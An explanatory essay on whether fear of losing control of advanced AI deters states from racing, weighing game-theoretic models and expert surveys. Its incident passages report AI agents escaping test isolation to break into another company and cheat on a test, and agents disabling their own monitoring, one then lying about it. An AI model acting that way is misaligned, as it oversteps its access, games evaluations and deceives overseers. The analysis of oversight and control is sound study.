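# Does the difficulty of controlling advanced AI deter states and groups from racing for it?

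## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Several large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are trying to build artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Many American politicians and executives describe the effort as a race with China. They expect the winner to gain faster economic growth and, on some accounts, military superiority over every other state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But many researchers think nobody yet knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than its makers.

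If those researchers are right, actors might in principle stop racing without being forced to. A builder who cannot control the system cannot use it to win anything, and is probably the first to suffer when it goes wrong. So an actor who believes that nobody can control a very capable AI should see no advantage in building it first, and should hold back out of self-interest. This would be self-deterrence, which is restraint that comes from the expected consequences of one's own act rather than from anyone else's threat.

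*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a careful version of the argument. It starts from the assumption, made by advocates of racing, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed rivals. It argues that a system that powerful would also threaten the survival of the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. It adds that the advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, and that in theory this is when the risk of losing control is highest. The paper takes no position on how likely that loss is. Its conclusion is also weaker than the claim above. Informed states would prefer that everyone held back, but each would still race if it expected the others to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the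 rival does.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all cognitive work, perhaps "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice" (Rendall and colleagues). An actor might think that AGI can be controlled but superintelligence can't. It would then have a reason to hurry to AGI, if it trusted itself to stop there.

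An actor races when it develops AI faster and less cautiously than it would if it had no rivals. A company that builds quickly because customers will pay for the product is not racing in this sense, because it would behave in much the same way without competitors.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Official definitions differ in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a literature review,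 found no agreed definition that policymakers could use.

Control is also different from alignment, which means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a fully aligned system stays controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also control one that is not aligned. A builder who doubts that its system shares its goals can therefore go ahead anyway, trusting safety measures to keep the system under control.

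Deliberate misuse is a separate danger that doesn't support the claim. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) follows a common division that groups loss of control with misaligned AI and treats misuse separately. An obedient AI that helps its owner conquer other countries is frightening to everyone except the owner. Fear of misuse therefore gives an actor no reason to abstain from racing, and it may give one a reason to build such an AI first. The two categories can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could cause loss of control on purpose by releasing a highly autonomous system. The prospect of losing control would not deter someone with that aim.

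### Five conditions

A government whose best laboratory could finish a superintelligent system within a year, a few months ahead of a rival state's laboratory, would stop for fear of losing control only if five things were true.

1. It believes that the danger is real. If its advisers are confident that monitoring will catch any system that misbehaves, the government sees an ordinary engineering hazard and carries on.
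2. It believes that the danger applies to its own system and not only to the rival's. Suppose it thinks the rival's engineers reckless and its own careful. The warning about losing control then becomes an argument for finishing first.
3. It values what it would lose more than the prize. Leaders who expect to lose a war, or to fall from power, within two years may prefer a gamble on the machine to a defeat they regard as certain.
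4. It thinks that holding back lowers the danger. If the rival will finish the same system six months later regardless, stopping changes who has the accident and little else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, concede that it may be warranted against an opponent certain to race. They reply that such certainty is implausible, and that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does.
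5. The people who hold these beliefs are the ones who decide. The laboratory's engineers may all be convinced while the cabinet is not, and then the work continues.

The last of these is more complicated in practice than a split between worried staff and unworried bosses. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary, but they stopped well short of deciding to slow down.

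If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. This is only an illustration, and the conditions are probably not independent, since a leader who takes the danger seriously in general is more likely to worry about their own country's laboratory too. An actor can sincerely fear losing control and still race because one of the other four conditions fails.

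### Two meanings of "uncontrollable"

People who call advanced AI uncontrollable may mean that nobody could ever control it, or that its developers will fail to control it if they build it in a hurry.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for something close to the permanent version. As Uuk and colleagues summarize his argument, a system that takes orders literally is unsafe, and perfect obedience is impossible even in theory, because no system can fully comply with the order "disobey me". Letting the system interpret what people want makes it safer in some respects but harder to predict, and people cannot reliably control what they cannot predict. He concludes that no system with some autonomy is under full control. This conclusion is about full control, and a builder may settle for less, as employers do with their employees.

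Katzke and Futerman present the version about haste, arguing that competition creates pressure to build superintelligence before adequate control measures exist. Their argument does not rule out a slower builder succeeding.

The two beliefs should lead to different conduct. An actor that thinks control is permanently impossible sees no safe pace and no benefit in a lead, so it should want every project stopped, including its own. An actor that thinks the danger comes from haste wants time. It can slow down if it is far ahead or has an agreement it trusts, but if a careless rival is close behind, it may speed up now to build a lead that lets it be careful later. Any restraint it shows is also temporary, ending when control methods improve or when someone persuades the leadership that they have. A state can therefore race harder because it sincerely believes that AI built in haste would be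 uncontrollable.

### How good is the evidence that control is difficult?

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the largest survey of expert opinion on this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 661 of them how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 51% of that group answered 10% or more. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median answer was 5% on three of its four questions about outcomes of this kind and 10% on the other. In a separate question, 57% rated getting AI to do what people want, not just what they ask for, as harder than other problems in AI. But 68% also thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad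 ones.

These numbers are alarming by the standards of any other industry, and they are nowhere near the belief that the claim starts from. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% still sees a 90% chance of avoiding it, and the prize has not disappeared. (The question does understate worry about control in one respect: a researcher might expect people to lose control and survive it.)

Another question in the same survey bears more directly on restraint. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change of speed affected all projects equally, so that nobody had to fear falling behind. Only 35% chose slower progress, while 39% chose faster. The published totals do not show whether the people who wanted to slow down were the same people who feared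 extinction. But across the profession as a whole, most people did not favor going slower, even though belief in some risk of catastrophe was widespread.

Responsible AI UK, however, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% of the researchers it surveyed worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The two results are compatible, because a person can see a 10% chance of a distant disaster and still worry more about disinformation.

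The experimental evidence is similarly qualified. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself to new machines. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", a judgement of the studies' quality, not an estimate of probability. None gave strong grounds for thinking that laboratory behaviour would carry over to real use. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

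Events in 2026 supplied some of what the laboratory studies lacked. In June an OpenAI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to cheat on the test. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the episode on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,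 reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

In October, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing routine coding work. One of them falsely told its user that it had not. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

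None of this meets the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since OpenAI regained control once it noticed the July attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents were inside another company's systems by 9 July, but the alert that exposed them did not come until 19 July. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that AI agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. The July attack, a coordinated break-in lasting several days, makes that judgement look dated.

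People who think control is achievable can point to the same incident. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before Hugging Face was breached. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. On this reading, the company largely knew how to prevent the break-in and had not taken the trouble to do so, which supports the view that haste is the problem. The case is weakened because OpenAI checked its monitors after it knew what to look for, and because the October agents interfered with the monitoring.

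The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts expect AI never to acquire the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument common among advocates of racing: alignment is a technical problem that computer scientists can solve, and they need the most advanced models to solve it, first to study and later to help with the research. Anyone who accepts this will doubt that holding back lowers the danger, because slowing AI down would slow safety research too. It is unclear how far results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, and this is probably the main point on which optimists and their opponents would have to persuade each other.

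### Four kinds of restraint

A state or group that fears losing control of advanced AI can refuse to build it, build it more slowly, build it with more precautions, or build it but not use it. In its strongest form, the claim predicts refusal, but examples of the other three responses are easier to find.

After the July break-in, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August it announced that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and it spoke of significant cost and delay. It also isolated its test environments more strictly, made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models and locked away the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according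 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fear of losing control therefore changed how a leading developer acted, at some expense to the company. It did not make OpenAI stop, since the August announcement also mentions an upcoming model, Astra.

The milder responses also protect less than they may seem to. If one developer delays, its rivals have time to catch up. If a developer takes precautions and trusts them, it can again hope to end up with a system it can use, which gives it a reason to continue. Keeping a system out of use would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove it.

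## When does fear of losing control make restraint the better choice?

Whether a state should hold back depends partly on how much it fears losing control of its own AI and partly on what it expects its rival to do. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how these two factors combine. Their models leave out most of real politics, and many of the input numbers are guesses. But they make it possible to ask how large the fear has to be for restraint to be the better choice, which verbal arguments usually leave vague.

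### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. Advocates of racing tend to see this as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
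|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

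In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A has no reason to break a pause that B is keeping, since racing would earn it 3 instead of 5. But if B races, A does better to race too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

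The strongest form of the claim that fear deters racing requires that holding back be best for A whatever B does, a situation game theorists call harmony. To turn a prisoner's dilemma into harmony, fear has to remove both the temptation to break a mutual pause and the pressure to join a race that B has started. Fear is much better at removing the temptation than the pressure.

### How likely does catastrophe have to be?

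The simplest calculation comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds, it loses control of the system with probability q, a catastrophe in which each side loses D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side, now at its mercy, loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner's system matters, because the post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one.

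A side that breaks a mutual pause can expect (1 − q)W − qD. That is less than the 0 it would get by keeping the pause when

q > W / (W + D).

Suppose W is 1 and D is 9, so catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. The threshold is then 10%. The table gives one side's expected payoff for a danger below the threshold and one above it.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
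| It builds alone | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% chance of catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because building alone beats a mutual pause. At 20% it is a stag hunt. The post's author considers a ratio of nine conservative and thinks 99 plausible, which would put the threshold at 1%. The post responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, a 50% threshold is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side tempted to break a mutual pause has a rival that isn't building.

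Experts' estimates of the danger are not clearly above the threshold. The median answer to most of the AI Impacts survey's questions about such outcomes was 5%. A government that accepted that figure would still be tempted to break a pause unless it considered catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as victory is good.

A reader of the post objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, or better. Extinction would kill everyone, but a winner could shape the whole future according to its own values, and its leaders might expect to live more or less forever. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if victory is twice as good as catastrophe is bad, it is 67%. The author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be. The reader answered that officials will start to think about it at about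 the same time as they start to take extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. The objection seems serious, because the model takes the ratio of D to W as given, and a warning that makes superintelligence sound more powerful may raise both D and W.

Fear of losing control is a much weaker reason for restraint when a rival is already building. At a danger (q) of 20%, joining the race is worth −1.8 and abstaining is worth −2.6, so joining is better. A higher q does not reverse this order, because the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one side builds or both do. Joining replaces certain defeat with an even chance of winning, a gain worth (1 − q)W, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

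A second builder may add to the danger, because two builders may hurry each other. If a lone rival has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, and W and D are as before, abstaining becomes the better choice once a two-sided race would raise that chance above about 29%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concedes in an author comment that if the loser's system could also cause catastrophe, holding back might be best even for a side that does it alone. A state that fears a race should therefore ask how much danger its own entry would add, which is harder to estimate than the total.

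The model also leaves out the cost of building. If the danger is 90%, joining the race is worth only a tenth of the prize, so a government should abstain if its project would cost more than that. A state that is nearly certain that nobody can control superintelligence therefore has a reason to hold back even when its rival doesn't, but only to save money, because the rival's system would probably destroy the state anyway.

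In a stag hunt, a state can hold back without being sure that its rival will too, and the more it fears a race, the less sure it needs to be. Holding back is the better choice if the state thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than (1 − q)W / qD. With W at 1 and D at 9, it needs to be 81% confident in its rival when the danger (q) is 12%, 44% confident when the danger is 20%, and only 11% confident when it is 50%. Katzke and Futerman rely on the same reasoning when they argue that a treaty on superintelligence would not need perfect verification, since states that both think a race would be terrible can tolerate considerable doubt about each other.

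### How much is it worth to be first?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treat the danger as a cost of hurrying. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

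(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where

- A is the value of developing AGI first;
- B is the value to the country that comes second, which is positive because it can adopt the technology later;
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first even though its rival accelerates, which is less than 0.5;
- c is the cost to each country if either accelerates, covering loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

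The left side is the gain from accelerating while the rival does not. Accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the gain is that increase multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4.

| One country's expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
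| It accelerates alone | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |

When the cost c is 1, each country is tempted to accelerate alone. When c is 4, neither is, and the countries are in what the report calls a coordination game, here a stag hunt. But at either value, a country whose rival accelerates gains 2.4 by accelerating too. Because that country bears c whatever it does, raising c never gives it a reason to hold back. This relies on the report's strong assumption that both countries bear the full cost even if the careful one finishes first.

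Reducing the value of finishing first discourages racing, just as increasing the fear of losing control does. If the second country could cheaply copy or buy what the first had developed, B might rise from 2 to 8. The gain from accelerating alone would then fall to 0.6, and a cost of 1 would be enough to outweigh it.

A race that goes on for years is not a single choice, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in successive rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress instead. In the simpler version, each country sticks with its opening choice until AGI arrives. Let r be the return per round when both keep the baseline pace, and f the return to a country that accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is then stable if

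((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r − f.

With c at 1 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint holds if its payoff per round is 0.16 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI rises to 50%, the difference has to be 1.4. So when fear is weak, a pause that depends on ordinary commercial returns becomes harder to keep as AGI approaches.

Conversely, fear strong enough to restrain a country in a single choice may fail over repeated rounds if accelerating is lucrative. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 4 (c = 4) and each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI. A country would still break the pause if accelerating earned it 0.18 more per round in the meantime. That gain is small compared with the loss, but the country collects it every round, and the catastrophe is probably some way off.

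The countries do better if they can respond to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both keep the baseline pace until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate permanently. If interim returns are the same at any pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheats gets its advantage of 2.4 only if AGI arrives before the other country reacts. Cheating is therefore worth 0.24, and it exposes the cheating country to the cost c permanently. A c of 1 is more than enough to prevent a race in this case, though it is too small when countries choose only once. At a 50% chance per round, cheating is worth 1.2, and a c of 1 no longer prevents a race. The strategy works only if each country quickly notices when the other speeds up.

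Repeated play doesn't always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In this model, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first, but adding existential risks that accumulate over time could make cooperation possible.

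### What changes when one state is ahead?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to have a lead. They also get a result that the other two models do not, because in their model a sufficiently frightened state should hold back even if its rival races. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.)

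Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, so its safety level s is 0.85. This figure is based loosely on surveys of experts. A state that pauses and wins has a perfectly safe system. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the share of the prize the loser misses, from nothing (0) to everything (1). W has a different meaning in the LessWrong post. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured relative to the value of a safe win.

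Who is likely to win also depends on the capability gap, Δ, which measures the leader's advantage, and on σ, which measures how uncertain the technology is. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, b is 1.5, and a state that races has an 82% chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses.

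Let v be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state should match its rival's pause when

C > [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × v − 1,

and it should pause even though its rival is racing when

C > [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × v − 1.

For equal states (v = 0.5) with W at 1, the first formula gives 1.59 and the second gives 8.86. So a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but a state should pause alone only if catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad.

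Now suppose that one state is ahead by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The laggard will pause only once C passes 3.56 if the leader pauses, or 16.4 if the leader races. The leader will pause at any value of C if the laggard does. It will pause even if the laggard races once C passes 1.35, because it would still have a 62% chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". Applying their formulas to these two cases gives the following ranges for C.

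| World | Stable outcome | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A clear lead can therefore make restraint harder or easier, depending on C. If C is 3, equal states could keep a mutual pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard would take advantage of a leader's caution. If C is 5, equal states still need trust, but unequal states both pause without it because the laggard knows the leader will not race. Whether real laggards would behave this way depends on how desperate they are, which the model leaves out.

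The thresholds depend on the other assumptions. For equal states, reducing W to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because hurrying improves a state's chances less when the technology is less predictable.

Making the race more dangerous can make pausing alone harder to justify. If racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, a mutual pause is stable once C passes 0.6, but pausing alone makes sense only when C is above 21. In this model, a racing state gains speed by accepting more risk. A more reckless rival is therefore harder to beat by moving slowly, so a state that fears such a rival has more reason to match its speed.

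Pausing alone can make sense in this model because it reduces the danger. A state that pauses against an equal rival still wins 18% of the time, and those wins carry no risk of catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. The LessWrong and RAND models lead to a different conclusion because, in them, holding back while the rival races does not reduce the danger. Fear can therefore remove the temptation to break a mutual pause, but it cannot make restraint the best reply to a race.

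The assumption that a pausing state can win with a perfectly safe system also limits what the paper shows. Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but it works more like very careful development, which is why their threshold for a mutual pause is so low. Each of two equal states that pause keeps an even chance of winning safely. In the LessWrong model, a side that pauses gives up the prize, so at the same 15% risk, catastrophe must be at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good to justify pausing. Roussel and colleagues' paper therefore covers the danger of haste, but not the case of a state that thinks nobody can ever control superintelligence, since such a state would see no safe win at any speed. The RAND model has the same limitation, because AGI always arrives in it and the baseline pace carries none of the cost c.

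None of this shows that states are frightened enough to hold back. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven explaining its paper to general readers, says that states may not have crossed the threshold, and claims only that racing is not always in a state's interest. All three models also assume that both sides see the same danger, which makes agreement look easier than it would be between governments that disagree about the risk.

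### Does a bigger prize bring a bigger danger?

Advocates of racing can object to any of these thresholds by saying that the prize is enormous. Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger grows with the prize, which is the trap in the title.

The LessWrong formula can be used to test this. If D stays at 9 and the prize triples from 1 to 3, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Racing for the larger prize is then unattractive only if the risk of losing control exceeds 25% or the catastrophe would be worse. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to expect both the risk and the severity to rise but don't estimate either, so their argument doesn't establish that the danger rises enough to make racing unattractive.

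They also assume that states care above all about their own survival and would race only to avoid being dominated, not to dominate others, which strengthens their conclusion. Such a state would gain little by winning compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, however much it dreads losing. If W is only 0.1 and D is still 9, a danger of just over 1% removes the temptation to break a pause. The assumption is plausible for a cautious government that is fairly content with its position, but much less convincing for one that wants to overturn the existing order or whose leaders expect great personal benefits from winning.

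Fear of losing control is only one part of the argument for restraint. A state would first have to finish its project without provoking an attack by a rival that feared being left defenceless. If it then kept control of the system, the few people in charge of the system would hold enough power to overthrow their own government. A state might decide not to race for either reason, even if it were quite confident that its engineers could control the system.

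Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which fear of losing control does not deter a state from building superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of China building it if the United States abstains. It regards Chinese domination as just as bad as human extinction, so it builds because abstaining is twice as likely to lead to the worst outcome. It would abstain if it thought its own chance of losing control was above 20%, or China's chance of building was below 10%.

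The answer also changes if extinction is much worse than defeat. When some scientists worried that testing an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. In the American case, a government that thought extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese domination would abstain, as long as it trusted China to keep control of the AI it built.

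Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing its payoffs in three steps. They first lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several risks. Some of these, such as misuse or a preventive war, would remain even if every AI system did what its developers intended. Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Testing a system for dangerous behaviour also achieves little if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the test finds some.

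Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. A small lead might not be enough, and the trailing side could steal the leader's model or sabotage its project. A state now gains nothing by breaking a mutual pause. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation brings benefits and reduces the other risks. This produces the stag hunt shown earlier.

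Fear of catastrophe has surprisingly little effect in this sequence. It changes the payoffs mainly in the opening step, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma afterward because racing alone still yields 4 and mutual restraint only 3. The benefits of cooperation and doubts about the prize account for the remaining changes. This is partly due to how the paper sets up its tables. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and if the paper had lowered that payoff too, fear alone might have removed the temptation to race. The paper describes its numbers as rough illustrations and leaves aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory.

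Their strongest argument is probably that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does, which the tables don't capture. In a stag hunt this can decide the outcome. In the LessWrong example with a 20% danger, a rival that sees a 50% chance of mutual restraint should hold back, but one that sees a 40% chance should race. A government that announces a crash programme as a precaution could easily lower its rival's estimate by that much, and would then face the race it had been worried about.

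## Why might actors race despite the danger?

A government that fears losing control of its own AI may still build it, either because it expects a rival to build one anyway or because it misjudges the danger, the rival or its own competence. A trustworthy agreement would ease the worry about a rival, but it would do little to deter a government that wrongly thinks its engineers have solved the control problem.

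### When the rival will build it anyway

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are stuck in a "suicide region", where both understand that advanced AI is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The mathematics behind the phrase comes from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the state that deployed it gains V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the state that comes second gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

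- for the state that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the state that comes second, −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. For example, if the system has a 50% chance of being safe, V is 20 and I is 1, then πV is 10 and being first is better.

| Expected payoff | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
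|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | −41 | −491 |
| Comes second | −50 | −500 |
| Gain from being first | 9 | 9 |

The suicide region is the range of values of V for which a state would rather deploy than come second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan proves that the region widens as D grows. This is because some states that would have gained by deploying at a lower D now expect to lose by it but still deploy, not because a larger D makes any additional state deploy.

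Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy. This leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys and both get 0, which is far better than −41. Given that assumption, fear cannot deter anyone, just as joining a race was the better choice in the LessWrong model at any danger short of certainty. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues differs because it begins before the race does. The argument explains well why a state that regards its rival as unstoppable would disregard the danger, but it isn't evidence that the United States or China is in that position. Tan notes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were issuing warnings, but it would also have sped up if governments had not believed them.

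Tan also predicts that "warning shots", or disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race, because the prize will be just as large. This prediction seems too strong. A serious accident could change each side's view of whether the other will go ahead, and that view is fixed in the model.

### When the rival seems careless

Fear of catastrophe can also push a state toward racing. If a state thinks its own system has a better chance of being safe than its rival's, D no longer cancels. The gain from being first becomes

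π(own)V − I + D × [π(own) − π(rival)].

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Suppose V and I are the same as before, and a state thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. Being first is then worth 21 to that state if D is 100, and 111 if D is 1,000. A state that thinks its own system is more likely to be safe therefore has more reason to race when the potential catastrophe is worse.

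By the same formula, a state that gave its own system a 50% chance of staying under control and its rival's 60% would do better to come second, by 1 when D is 100 and by 91 when D is 1,000. Fear would then deter it even if the rival was certain to deploy. But the state would have to think its adversary's engineers more careful than its own, which is presumably rare. If both governments think themselves the more careful, at least one is wrong, but both still have the premium.

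### Cutting corners to win

Most developers have to decide how much care to take, which is a finer choice than whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision in a competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Later researchers have extended the model, which has four main ingredients.

- **Capability.** Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.
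- **Safety level.** Each team chooses a level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
- **Enmity.** A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe one. If the enmity e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
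- **The number of teams,** n.

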